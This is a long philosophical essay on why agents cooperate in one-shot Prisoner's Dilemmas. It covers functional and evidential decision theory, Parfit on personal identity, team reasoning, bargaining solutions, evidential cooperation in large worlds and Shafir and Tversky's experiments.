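Suppose a player learns for certain that her copy has cooperated. With the payoffs in the first table, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a self-interested causal reasoner defects. A player who counts both payoffs as her own compares the totals, which are 6 if she cooperates and 5 if she defects, so she cooperates.

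A self-interested evidential reasoner defects too. Like the copy who moved second in the earlier example, she has nothing left to infer about the other's move.

A functional reasoner's choice depends on how the copy came to make its move. The closest case in Yudkowsky and Soares is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same version to illustrate how observations should change a chooser's beliefs. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if she expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A chooser who sees two full boxes can take both, for $1,001,000, or only the $1,000,000. Causal and evidential reasoners take both boxes, but a functional reasoner leaves the $1,000.

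People who choose like this usually end up richer, even though they seem to be throwing money away. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who would leave the thousand on seeing the million, and take it otherwise, can expect $990,010. Someone who would take both boxes whatever she saw can expect $11,000, because she will nearly always find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential reasoner would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million before choosing. They find it alarming that a theory of rational choice could lead someone to pay to avoid information.

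Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which they argue has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but is very good at detecting lies. Once the traveller is safe, she gains nothing by paying, yet only people who would pay get the lift. Many people think she should pay, even though they would take both transparent boxes.

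A causal theorist can answer, much as Joyce's chooser did, that someone who can already see the million can't lose it by also taking the thousand.

In the dilemma, suppose the copy moved first, after working out how she would respond. If it had expected her to exploit it, it would have defected and got 1 instead of 0. Its cooperation therefore depended on what her procedure does when she learns that the copy has cooperated. A functional reasoner cooperates, because she gets 3 by doing so and would have got 1 if her procedure responded to cooperation with defection.

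Suppose that both copies chose without knowing the other's move, and a guard then tells one of them what the other did and lets her change her move. The other copy never heard from the guard or considered what she would do if she had. Functional decision theory treats an observation as a new input to the procedure, and a procedure can give different outputs for different inputs. The informed copy's new choice is therefore not an output that the other copy also produced. If she considers only this act, she can defect and take 5.

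Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses a policy that gives a response to everything she might observe. If the guard was equally likely to visit either copy, a functional reasoner who chooses policies cooperates even after his visit, for the same reason as the updateless agent described earlier. But if she alone had known about the guard, and had known that he would come to her, she would have had no such reason to cooperate.

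In all these versions she wants only her own payoff, and what changes is how much the other player's move depends on hers. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) illustrates this with a game in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. A functional agent cooperates with its twin but defects against an opponent that doesn't share its decision function. A player who counted both payoffs as her own would cooperate with either opponent, because cooperating raises the total from 11 to 14 if the other player cooperates and from 8 to 11 if the other player defects.

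### A copy that has already defected

If the copy has defected, self-interested players of all three kinds defect as well. With the first table's payoffs, defecting gives them 1 instead of 0, and no sensible policy rewards a defector. A player who counts both payoffs as her own still cooperates, because the total is then 5 (0 for her and 5 for her copy) instead of 2.

With the second payoff table, from the discussion of team reasoning, she defects, as a follower of Regan's theory would, because cooperating would lower the total from 6 to 5. Yet she identifies just as closely with her copy's payoffs as before.

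| Player | Copy cooperated, first table | Copy defected, first table | Copy cooperated, second table | Copy defected, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, causal or evidential | Defects (5 against 3) | Defects (1 against 0) | Defects (5 against 4) | Defects (3 against 0) |
| Self-interested, functional, where the copy anticipated her response | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
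| Counts both payoffs as her own | Cooperates (6 against 5) | Cooperates (5 against 2) | Cooperates (8 against 5) | Defects (6 against 5) |

A forum essay on why people cooperate presents this kind of identification as unusually secure. It describes two monks whom the police question separately after a tax scandal closes their monastery. If both stay silent, each gets a year in prison, and if both testify, each gets three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets five. The monks feel nothing for each other and will never meet again, so neither affection nor the hope of reward can explain cooperation. But their training has convinced each of them that what he calls "me" isn't confined to one body. Each counts the other's years in prison as his own, so both stay silent. The essayist thinks the same reason applies to a clone that has already moved, even one that has defected, and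 argues that the payoffs can't undermine identification as long as the boundary of the self doesn't change.

With these prison sentences, the reasoning works. If the other monk stays silent, silence leads to a total of 2 years for the pair and testifying leads to 5. If the other testifies, silence leads to 5 and testifying to 6. If the police reduce the sentence for double testimony from 3 years each to 2, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma for two selfish prisoners. But a monk who expects the other to testify should now testify too, because the pair will then serve 4 years in total instead of 5. Two monks who expect this of each other will serve 4 years between them when they could have served 2.

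The essayist is right that changing the prison sentences needn't change whom a monk counts as himself. But it can change what he should do, and then identifying with the other monk no longer guarantees cooperation. The essay describes a monk as choosing the outcome with the shortest total sentence, although he can choose only whether he himself talks. He has identified with the other monk's outcomes, but to look for the best pair of moves, he would also have to treat the two monks as one agent, as team reasoning requires.

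It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm that a monk has a wider self. A monk who cares equally about both prison sentences, but thinks of the other monk as a separate man, would make the same move whatever the sentences were, even though he would describe himself differently.

### Two robots and the word "my"

Two identical robots face each other, each with a tray in front of it. Both run the same program, which is to get as many tokens as possible into "my tray". The payoffs in the first table are the numbers of tokens each tray receives. The robots are in conflict because "my tray" refers to the left tray for one and the right tray for the other. Preferences like these are called indexical, and they explain how exact copies can be opponents.

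Now suppose the engineer replaces "my tray" with "the left tray" in both programs, so that both robots have the same goal. Whatever the other does, the left robot fills the left tray faster by defecting, and the right robot fills it faster by cooperating. Together, these moves put five tokens in the left tray and none in the right, which is the best result for both robots. They share a goal even though they make different moves. With the original program, they might have made the same move while each tried to fill its own tray.

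If the programs refer to both trays, each robot wants the highest total, so both cooperate and get 6 tokens in total. When neither robot's preference refers to the robot that holds it, both assign the same value to each result, and the dilemma disappears. With the second table's payoffs, however, they would still have to coordinate, like the two benevolent players described earlier.

Indexical preferences cause trouble for a single agent too, if someone can copy it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, or thinks she is equally likely to become either, so she wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units. But the chooser will also be an egoist,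 and will take 1 unit for itself. So if she could rewrite her goals before the copying, she would have a selfish reason to make them less selfish.

Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares only about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. The third begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Dai thinks the first and third would want to change themselves, and that the second can't be a model of human beings, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

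Under the third design, two copies with the same memories and identical cells would each count the other's payoffs as her own until the guard spoke to one of them. That copy would then have heard something the other hadn't, so she would stop caring about the other's payoffs, and the two would become opponents.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this instability among the unsolved problems of decision theory. Updateless decision theory avoids it by assuming that agents have no indexical values, though people seem to have them. A defender of the first answer can't easily make the same assumption, because it removes the separate interests that make cooperation between copies a problem.

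### One person as many selves

A player who takes 5 from her cooperating copy assumes that her own future matters to her and her copy's doesn't. In the prison version of the game, nearly everything at stake lies in the future. A prisoner who confesses tonight may keep her future self out of a cell years from now, but by then that person may have little in common with her. If she should make sacrifices for that person, it is unclear why she shouldn't also make them for her copy in the next cell.

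Parfit (1984) builds an argument on this question in *Reasons and Persons* by comparing two theories of rationality. On the self-interest theory, each person should try to make her own life go as well as possible, while on the present-aim theory she should do whatever best achieves the aims she has now. The present-aim theory can defeat itself over time. Parfit writes that at each moment he best achieves his current aims if he wastes no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at every later moment. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with "I at each time" in place of "each of us" and "I over time" in place of "we".

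A self-interest theorist may take this as proof that the present-aim theory is mistaken. A present-aim theorist can reply that the theory is only about what to do at each time, and at each time it succeeds. But the self-interest theorist gives the same kind of reply when two self-interested prisoners do badly, since her theory is only about what is best for each person. Parfit accepts that reply on its own terms and doesn't think the dilemma refutes the self-interest theory. He argues that someone who uses the reply to defend defection can't then dismiss it when it is used to defend a person who ignores her own future.

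Parfit also doubts that being the same person is as deep a fact as most people think. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, but he thinks his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. This gives the patient a reason to care about both survivors before the operation, but less clearly gives either survivor a reason to care about the other, since neither will go on to live the other's life. The egoist in the copying example is in much the same position.

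*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) ties the moral weight of identity to the strength of the psychological connections between a person at different times. A later self weakly connected to an earlier one may be less bound by the earlier one's promises. If a player treated her copy similarly, she might give its payoffs some fraction *w* of the weight she gives her own. If the copy has cooperated in the first game, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate if *w* is at least 2/3. If it has defected, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. She needs a closer connection to repay a cooperator than to help a defector, because she gives up 2 points to give the cooperator 3, but only 1 point to give the defector 4. In the second game, no weight up to 1 would lead her to cooperate with a known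 defector.

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, applies the theory of team reasoning to a person's successive selves. She models a smoker as a series of momentary agents, each of whom would most like to smoke today and have the later ones give up. An agent who abstains loses the pleasure of a cigarette, while most of the benefit goes to later agents. If each asks only "What should I do now?", the person smokes for life.

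The momentary agents move one after another, so Gold compares them to two farmers described by the philosopher David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. If the second farmer helps today, the first will already have benefited and will gain nothing by returning the favour tomorrow. The second foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Someone who is giving up smoking faces a version of the known-move test every morning. Yesterday's self has already abstained, and today's self can take advantage of that by enjoying a cigarette. The comparison isn't perfect, because a farmer can return a favour, but today's self can do nothing for yesterday's except carry out her plan.

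Gold's smoker can instead ask what she, as a person over time, should do. Gold distinguishes this from caring about later selves, since a self who cares about them may still give herself extra weight. By the calculation above, a self who gave another self's payoffs half the weight of her own would still take 5 for herself instead of 3 for each of them. Caring about later selves also differs from making a plan with them and doing one's part in it.

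The evidence is suggestive. Gold cites work by the psychologist Daniel Bartels and colleagues, who found that people who felt more connected to their later selves were more willing to wait for a larger reward, and that increasing this feeling made people more patient. But she notes that feeling connected to a later self isn't the same as sharing agency with it, and might simply make people kinder to that self. She also points to borderline personality disorder, in which an unstable sense of self often occurs with severe impulsiveness. This is weaker support than it seems, because both symptoms are used to diagnose the disorder, so many patients will have both by definition.

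### What makes an agent one

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, thinks it is misleading to picture a person as a series of selves who need each other's cooperation. Asking why today's self should cooperate with tomorrow's assumes that today's self already has reasons of her own that don't involve the future. But careers, friendships and even most small actions take time, and someone engaged in them has to identify with her future to be what she is now. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

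Korsgaard gives a similar account of unity at a single moment. When surgeons have disconnected the hemispheres of a person's brain, the two sides can sometimes act separately. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm while pushing her away with the other. If the hemispheres keep sending the body contradictory signals, neither can get anything done, so they have to coordinate. On Korsgaard's view, a person is one agent because she must act and has only one body to act with. The person must also think of herself as something that exists over and above her conflicting desires and chooses between them.

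The twins in the dilemma are under no such pressure. They have two bodies, so if one cooperates while the other defects, both succeed in acting, and the game assigns a payoff to that outcome. Korsgaard says in a note that several copies of someone, existing at the same time, would not be one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. By this standard, the twins' perfect agreement doesn't make them one agent. Two people who can communicate may become a single agent for a particular activity, but the twins' separate cells keep them from communicating.

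Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian replies like Korsgaard's fail to break the link Parfit makes between his account of identity and his conclusions about rationality. One difficulty is that the need to act with one body doesn't settle how much a person should sacrifice for her later self, since someone who lives from day to day can also act with her one body.

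Rovane (2017) argues in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* that an agent is unified by a commitment to bring a set of beliefs and values together and act on what they jointly support, rather than by a body. A human being starts life with the capacity for agency, but an agent exists only where there is such a commitment. People make it for projects that need it. Some projects need unity across a whole human life, some across only part of one, and some across several lives, so an agent can be larger or smaller than a human being.

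Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to design a PhD programme. If its members argue and then vote, a student who asks why the programme has a certain requirement can only learn that most of them voted for it. Instead, the members might pool all their thoughts and work out what these support together. The department could then give the student a real reason, though perhaps not one that any single member had arrived at. Rovane thinks the department is then literally an agent, and that while its members are thinking from its point of view, they aren't separate agents cooperating. Theorists of team reasoning, by contrast, usually assume that individual people remain agents even when they treat the group as an agent.

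On Rovane's account, thoughts belong to one agent only if they serve together as a basis for deliberation, so two copies are not one agent merely because they have the same thoughts. If each twin asks which choice is best for herself, there are two deliberations with the same content. To become one agent, the twins would need a common project, such as keeping their total prison time short, and each would have to treat what either of them knew as a reason for both. The guard's news would then be information for the pair, even though only one of them had heard it, and it would give her no reason to defect.

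Even then, one of them might defect. Rovane points out that a group agent usually takes up only some of what its human members think and do. The rest can belong to other agents, each somewhat smaller than a human being and with its own projects. A professor can work out the best programme from the department's point of view and still want her mornings free. Similarly, a twin could take part in the joint project and still want the 5 for projects of her own outside it.

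## Agents with different goals, beliefs or power

The twins want different things, but their choices mirror each other, so each knows what the same choice would be for the other. Most potential partners are less well matched, as they may have different options, disagree about the facts, or have very unequal amounts to offer. If similar reasoning leads only copies to cooperate, it matters little outside thought experiments.

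### A trade with three possible bargains

Suppose Rose grows apples and Bill owns a van. Rose can leave up to three baskets of apples on Bill's doorstep. Each basket costs her 1 and is worth 2 to him. Bill can leave the van at her farm for a day, which costs him 1 and is worth 4 to her. They decide separately, can't talk, and will never deal with each other again. Rose's payoff comes first:

| | Bill lends the van | Bill keeps the van |
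|---|---|---|
| Rose gives nothing | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Rose gives one basket | 3, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Rose gives two baskets | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Rose gives three baskets | 1, 5 | −3, 6 |

Rose and Bill each do better by giving nothing, whatever the other does, but if both give nothing, both get 0. Three outcomes would be better for both. In a symmetric game, a superrational player compares the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move, but Rose and Bill can't make the same move, because she has no van to lend and he has no apples. She might read "choose as he would" loosely, as "be generous if he would be", but she still wouldn't know how many baskets to leave, since she would rather leave one and he would rather get three.

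Even if Rose and Bill run the same decision procedure, that procedure still needs a rule for dividing the gains. One possible rule is to pick whichever of the three bargains has the highest total payoff, which is the one with three baskets, for a total of 6. But this rule treats one unit of Rose's payoff as equal to one unit of Bill's. If we divided the numbers for Bill's payoffs by four, which wouldn't change what he wants, the bargain with one basket would have the highest total.

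Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, ran into this difficulty while working on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she spends all her money on a single cause. If her policy is to buy at a price of *x* pounds, the cause loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails, so on average it gains

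½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She should therefore buy at any price below about 67p. She can decide this without settling how likely tails is now that she is awake, which philosophers disagree about.

Sleeping Beauty can assume she will choose alike on both days, because she is in the same state each time. Armstrong extends this to agents who aren't identical by defining a "linking", a restriction on the pairs of decisions two agents might reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, since players who believe it both cooperate, but "we will choose differently" is not, since players who believe it both defect. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same.

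Some differences do little harm to this kind of cooperation. Suppose that on each waking there is an even chance that Beauty likes the coupon's colour and values it at 5p more. The belief "We will decide alike" is still self-confirming at prices below about 67p, where she always buys, and above about 72p, where she never does. It fails only between those prices, because if she held it she would buy when she liked the colour and refuse when she didn't, so her decisions could differ from one waking to another.

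Rose and Bill's problem is harder because there are too many self-confirming linkings. "Either two baskets and the van, or nothing" comes true if both believe it, but so do the versions with one basket and with three. Armstrong concedes that agents in unequal positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns a decision into a negotiation. He says his theory is incomplete without an agreed method of division, but he assumes there is one because the Sleeping Beauty problem can be solved without it.

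### Extending superrationality to unequal games

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, tries to find the answer in the payoffs themselves. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that both things would still be true if either had chosen differently. His procedure has three steps:

1. Find the highest payoff that each player can guarantee herself.
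2. Cross out every outcome that gives any player less than that, because a player who foresaw it would have chosen something else.
3. Repeat, ignoring the outcomes already crossed out, until only one is left or none.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the first table's payoffs, each player can guarantee herself 1, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. After that, cooperating guarantees 3, so the second round removes mutual defection. The players end up cooperating, and the argument doesn't rely on the game being symmetric.

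The procedure can therefore handle games like this one, in which the players' positions are quite different:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

On the standard analysis, the first player chooses Bottom, which is best for her whatever the other does. The second player answers with Right, and they get 5 and 6. In Fourny's procedure, the first player can guarantee herself 5 and the second 3, so only three outcomes remain after the first round: 6 and 8, 8 and 5, and 5 and 6. Top can now lead only to 6 for the first player, and Left only to 8 for the second. Only Top and Left gives both players that much, and it is better for both than the standard result.

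A causal theorist will object that the first player could switch from Top to Bottom and get 7. Fourny replies that if she had chosen Bottom, the second player would have foreseen it and avoided Left, because Left would then have given him nothing. Anyone who rejected this kind of reasoning for twins will reject it here too.

Fourny proved that the procedure leaves at most one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for everyone. But it can leave none, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other. Each gets 0 if neither swerves and 2 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The first round crosses out the crash. Going straight then seems to guarantee each driver 3, and since they can't both get 3, the second round crosses out the remaining outcomes. Hofstadter's simpler rule would have had both drivers swerve. The procedure also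 fails in a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. When researchers tried it on 12 million games with three moves per player, it gave an answer in about 9 million.

The procedure does give an answer for Rose and Bill. Each can guarantee 0 by giving nothing, so the first round keeps only the three bargains and the outcome in which nobody gives anything. Each possible gift from Rose now leads to exactly one bargain, so she can count on 3 by leaving one basket. Bill can count on only 1 by lending the van, which is what he gets from the worst of the three bargains. Only the one-basket bargain survives. If Rose could also leave three-fifths of a basket, the procedure would choose that, and Bill would gain just 0.2. Rose would get nearly all the benefit because she controls how much she gives, which is hard to defend as fair.

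### Cooperation with distant strangers

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds, which applies superrationality to agents who will never interact. The universe may be so large that it contains many civilisations too far apart to affect each other, some of which reason much as people do. Someone who cares about what happens everywhere could then treat her choice as evidence of theirs. If she gives some weight to their values, they probably give some weight to hers.

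Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which each agent works out what the deal would be and does her part, without any actual bargaining. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob, in another part of the universe, has 5. A unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her wherever it is spent. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, and spending *y* units on it in one place is worth √(2*y*) to him.

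If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. But even a little spending by Alice would help Bob a lot, because nobody in her region has spent anything on his goal. If each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, she gets about 11.3 and he gets about 3.85.

Many other divisions would also benefit both. Treutlein chose this one using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. For Rose and Bill, the products are 3 with one basket, 6 with two and 5 with three, so the Nash solution selects two baskets if they can't randomise. The highest total, Fourny's procedure and the Nash solution therefore select three different bargains. Measuring Bill's payoffs in different units would multiply all three products by the same factor, so the Nash solution would still select two baskets.

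The choice of rule matters because distant agents have to settle on the same one without talking. Treutlein proved that, when returns change smoothly, they can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In Harsanyi's theorem, a single merged successor had to maximise such a sum, but here many separate agents must arrive at the same weights. Suppose their weights differ, so that one civilisation gives up 2 units of Alice's utility for 1 of Bob's, while another gives up 2 of Bob's for 1 of Alice's. If both stopped, Alice and Bob would each gain 1.

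Treutlein thinks distant agents might converge on the Nash solution because it is simple and follows from several sets of plausible principles. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility. The Nash solution has at least one serious rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most that each player could have gained. Suppose two players share a goal, a third has a different one, and they have one extra unit of benefit to divide between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, while the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the goal with two supporters. Treutlein prefers the Nash division, but an equally thoughtful civilisation might prefer the equal one.

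### How much correlation is enough?

Even if everyone knows the right bargain, an agent should do her part only if her choice is strong enough evidence of what others will do. Treutlein gives an example with two equally common goals. Each player can produce either 3 units for her own goal or 2 for each goal. Players with the same goal always act alike. Let *p* be the probability that those with the other goal compromise if she does, and *p*′ the probability that they compromise if she doesn't. With *m* other players, half of whom share her goal, she expects

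2 + *m* + *mp* if she compromises, and

3 + 1.5*m* + *mp*′ if she doesn't.

Compromising is better when *p* − *p*′ is greater than 1/2 + 1/*m*. With only one other player, the difference must exceed 1.5, which is impossible. With ten others it must exceed 0.6, and with a vast number, a little over 0.5 is enough. A large world helps because what a player gives up by compromising becomes negligible next to the effect of everyone else's choices. But even then, weak correlation is enough only if the trade is very good. If compromising produced 10 units for the other goal instead of 2, a difference of just over 0.1 would be enough in a large world.

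Cooperation is also worth less if agents with the other goal are rare. Suppose both sides have equal resources, and the benefit to each goal in each place is the square root of what the local agent spends on it. If each side thinks that half of all agents have the other goal, each spends half its resources on that goal and expects to gain about 41 per cent. If each thinks that only a quarter do, perhaps because it takes its own existence as evidence that its kind is common, each spends 10 per cent on the other goal and expects to gain about 5 per cent. The gain is smaller because there are fewer partners and each gives less. Treutlein found that the gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns.

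These calculations take the correlations as given. In practice, an agent has to estimate how a different mind would respond to reasoning like hers, while that mind is trying to do the same with her. Treutlein thinks this makes it impossible to separate the estimate from the choice. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, doubted that the idea has practical implications for humans, partly because of a similar concern.

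Correlation between agents' choices doesn't determine which bargain they reach either. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one given what it indicates about the others' choices. Any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium, so correlated choices permit a wide range of bargains, much as repeated play and program games do.

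### What the weaker side can expect

The Nash solution measures gains from what would happen without a deal. Each agent might then pursue her own goal, but a powerful agent might instead threaten something worse. Suppose that if they failed to trade, Rose could make Bill worse off by 4 without losing anything herself. His gains from the three bargains would then be 5, 7 and 9, and the products of their gains would be 15, 14 and 9. The solution would switch from two baskets to one, even though Rose never carries out the threat.

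Nobody can deliver a threat to a civilisation they can't reach, but agents who work out what they would have agreed to might also work out what they would have threatened. Treutlein leaves open which starting point they should use for bargaining. He shows that a bargain based on threats can leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

Larger groups have a further problem, because some members may do better by making a separate deal. Cooperation between two players can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Sometimes no bargain can both protect everyone from that loss and give every subgroup a reason to stay.

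An agent with nothing to offer is in the weakest position. In one of Treutlein's examples, the first player can give up 1 to provide the second with 3, but the second can't usefully repay her. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount, then maximising the sum. Under that rule, the first player should make the gift, though she would do better not to take part. Treutlein rejects the rule because a compromise should benefit everyone who joins it.

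Some people have hoped that a powerful AI that followed functional decision theory would leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. Critics reply that this misunderstands the theory, which recommends cooperating when that gets the agent more of what it wants and doesn't make agents friendly to one another. If humans could give such an AI nothing it valued, reasoning like them would not by itself give it a motive to share.

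### Shared goals, different diagnoses

Two agents can also face a Prisoner's Dilemma when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose two doctors want to save a village from an epidemic. The first is convinced that it is malaria and the second that it is bird flu, and they have no time to compare their evidence. The first can give up 5,000 malaria treatments to get 10,000 bird flu treatments. The second can give up 5,000 bird flu treatments to get 10,000 malaria treatments. Their choices change the village's supplies as follows:

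| | Second doctor swaps | Second doctor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor swaps | +5,000 malaria, +5,000 bird flu | −5,000 malaria, +10,000 bird flu |
| First doctor refuses | +10,000 malaria, −5,000 bird flu | No change |

The first doctor thinks only the malaria treatments will help. Whatever her colleague does, swapping would leave the village with 5,000 fewer of them, so she seems to have a duty to refuse. Her colleague reasons the same way about bird flu. The village gets nothing extra if both refuse, but if both swap, each doctor believes it has gained 5,000 useful treatments.

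This conflict comes entirely from what the doctors believe. It differs from the one between the two robots with their trays because neither doctor is selfish and neither goal refers to the person who holds it. The earlier remedies still apply. Under the formula for evidential decision theory, the first doctor should swap if the chance that her colleague makes the matching choice is above 75 per cent. A functional reasoner can ask what her procedure should choose, whichever diagnosis the doctor using it is sure of. If the answer is to swap, both doctors act against their own diagnoses, and each expects a better result than if both had followed them.

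The first doctor also has a simpler reason to swap if she is less than two-thirds confident that the disease is malaria. In that case, whatever her colleague does, 10,000 treatments that might work are worth more than 5,000 that probably will. The dilemma arises only if both doctors remain more than two-thirds confident in their own diagnoses after learning that they disagree.

The doctors can set their difference aside fairly easily. If they began with the same beliefs and weigh evidence the same way, each can ask, "What would I do if I had seen what my colleague saw?" This is harder if they disagree about how to weigh evidence, or if only one of them follows causal decision theory. They then differ in the reasoning that was supposed to link their choices, and "me, but with a different way of reasoning" may not describe anyone in particular.

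Theorists also disagree about whether it matters how the doctors came to believe that their choices are linked. Some think it makes no difference to what the doctors should do given their beliefs. If both hold the same beliefs and use the same decision theory, they should cooperate, even if they arrived at those beliefs by unrelated routes. Others focus on when such beliefs are true, and point out that two people can both believe in a link that isn't there. A player who feels linked to someone who always cooperates will cooperate too, though her partner would have cooperated even if she had defected.

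### Is it enough to share goals?

Wei Dai and Richard Ngo have debated how much shared goals help agents coordinate. Dai thinks that agents with the same goals can coordinate much more easily, because they have no reason to lie to each other or to benefit at each other's expense. Such groups might form through a goal-rewriting deal like the one described earlier, or when copies of one agent outcompete less united rivals. Functional and updateless decision theory were partly attempts to explain how advanced agents could coordinate without shared goals, but Dai thinks years of work on them have not produced a good explanation.

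Ngo replied that sharing goals is different from trusting each other. He gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. Dai objected that these citizens don't share goals in his sense, because each would rather others took the risk. Dai meant agents with the same utility function over the whole history of the world and the same initial beliefs.

Ngo accepted that the citizens were only the closest real example, but he maintained that even citizens who cared only about ending the dictatorship might fail to act if they had no common knowledge of one another's intentions. Agents with identical goals may also be unsure that their goals are identical. Suppose one agent has 10 units of a resource that a second agent could turn into 11 units of benefit for the first agent's goal. If the second agent secretly had a different goal, the resource would be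 wasted. The first agent should hand it over only if she is more than about 91 per cent sure that the second shares her goal. If she is 90 per cent sure, she keeps it, and if the second agent does share her goal, they miss out on one unit of benefit.

Ngo thinks agents need something like ethics, meaning habits such as honesty that each member of a group values. These habits can support trust even between people who want different things. In some small towns, for example, sellers leave goods beside an honesty box and trust customers to pay. Sharing goals doesn't guarantee such habits, and a group may even share values that discourage cooperation, as in honour cultures that treat some kinds of cooperativeness as weakness.

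Dai thinks ordinary game theory explains the honesty box. A thief saves the price of a small item but risks being seen and losing their reputation. If the item costs £5 and their reputation is worth £1,000, a 1 per cent chance of being seen is enough to deter theft. Dai accepts that people who can't recalculate every time might rely on habit, which could explain why someone pays even when all the neighbours are away. But he doubts that such habits matter much when the stakes are very high.

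Ngo sees the customer who pays when nobody is watching as a sign that game theory is the wrong framework. Game theory derives each agent's strategy from that agent's goals, but he thinks groups instil habits in their members, who never worked them out themselves.

The example of the two doctors partly supports both Ngo and Dai. The doctors share a goal and still face a dilemma, as Ngo would expect. But if they had an hour to talk, they would have good reason to compare evidence honestly, as Dai would expect, because both would want to treat whichever disease the village had. Two doctors who each wanted to protect their own patients would have less reason to be honest, even though they would need honesty more.

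## What people and AI agents do in single encounters

Many people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they know they will play only once, and Gold and Colman report that experiments have invariably found such players. Experimenters can't tell why people cooperate just by counting cooperators, because nearly every account in the dispute can explain some cooperation. They learn more by changing something that should matter on one account but not on another. For example, they can reveal the other player's move, make the two players seem more alike, or draw attention to a group that both belong to.

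With the payoffs in the first table, the accounts make these predictions:

| A player who... | learns that the other has cooperated | thinks the other is more like her | notices that they share a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasons causally and wants only her own payoff | still defects | still defects | still defects |
| treats her choice as evidence of the other's | switches to defecting | cooperates more | cooperates more only if sharing a group suggests they think alike |
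| cares equally about both payoffs | still cooperates | still cooperates | still cooperates |
| reasons as a team | still cooperates | changes only if likeness makes her think "we" | cooperates more |
| follows a habit from repeated play | returns the favour | shows no clear change | cooperates more if she usually meets group members again |

The first column of predictions is the most useful because only the evidential reasoner has a reason to switch to defecting when told that the other player has cooperated. A functional reasoner might keep cooperating with an exact copy that had anticipated her response, but strangers in a laboratory have little reason to think they are playing exact copies.

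### When people learn the other player's move

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) ran this test in *Thinking through Uncertainty*. Eighty Princeton students played a long series of games on a computer, with a new opponent each time. Some were Prisoner's Dilemmas that paid 75 each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, 85 to a lone defector and 25 to a lone cooperator. Each dilemma came up three times, scattered among the other games. One time the student didn't know the opponent's move, another time she knew the opponent had cooperated, and another time she knew the opponent had defected.

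Students cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. If they had only been weighing up the two possible moves, the last figure should have fallen between the other two. Since the same students faced all three versions, in at least 18 per cent of cases (37 − 16 − 3) a student must have cooperated without knowing the other player's move but defected in both versions where the move was known.

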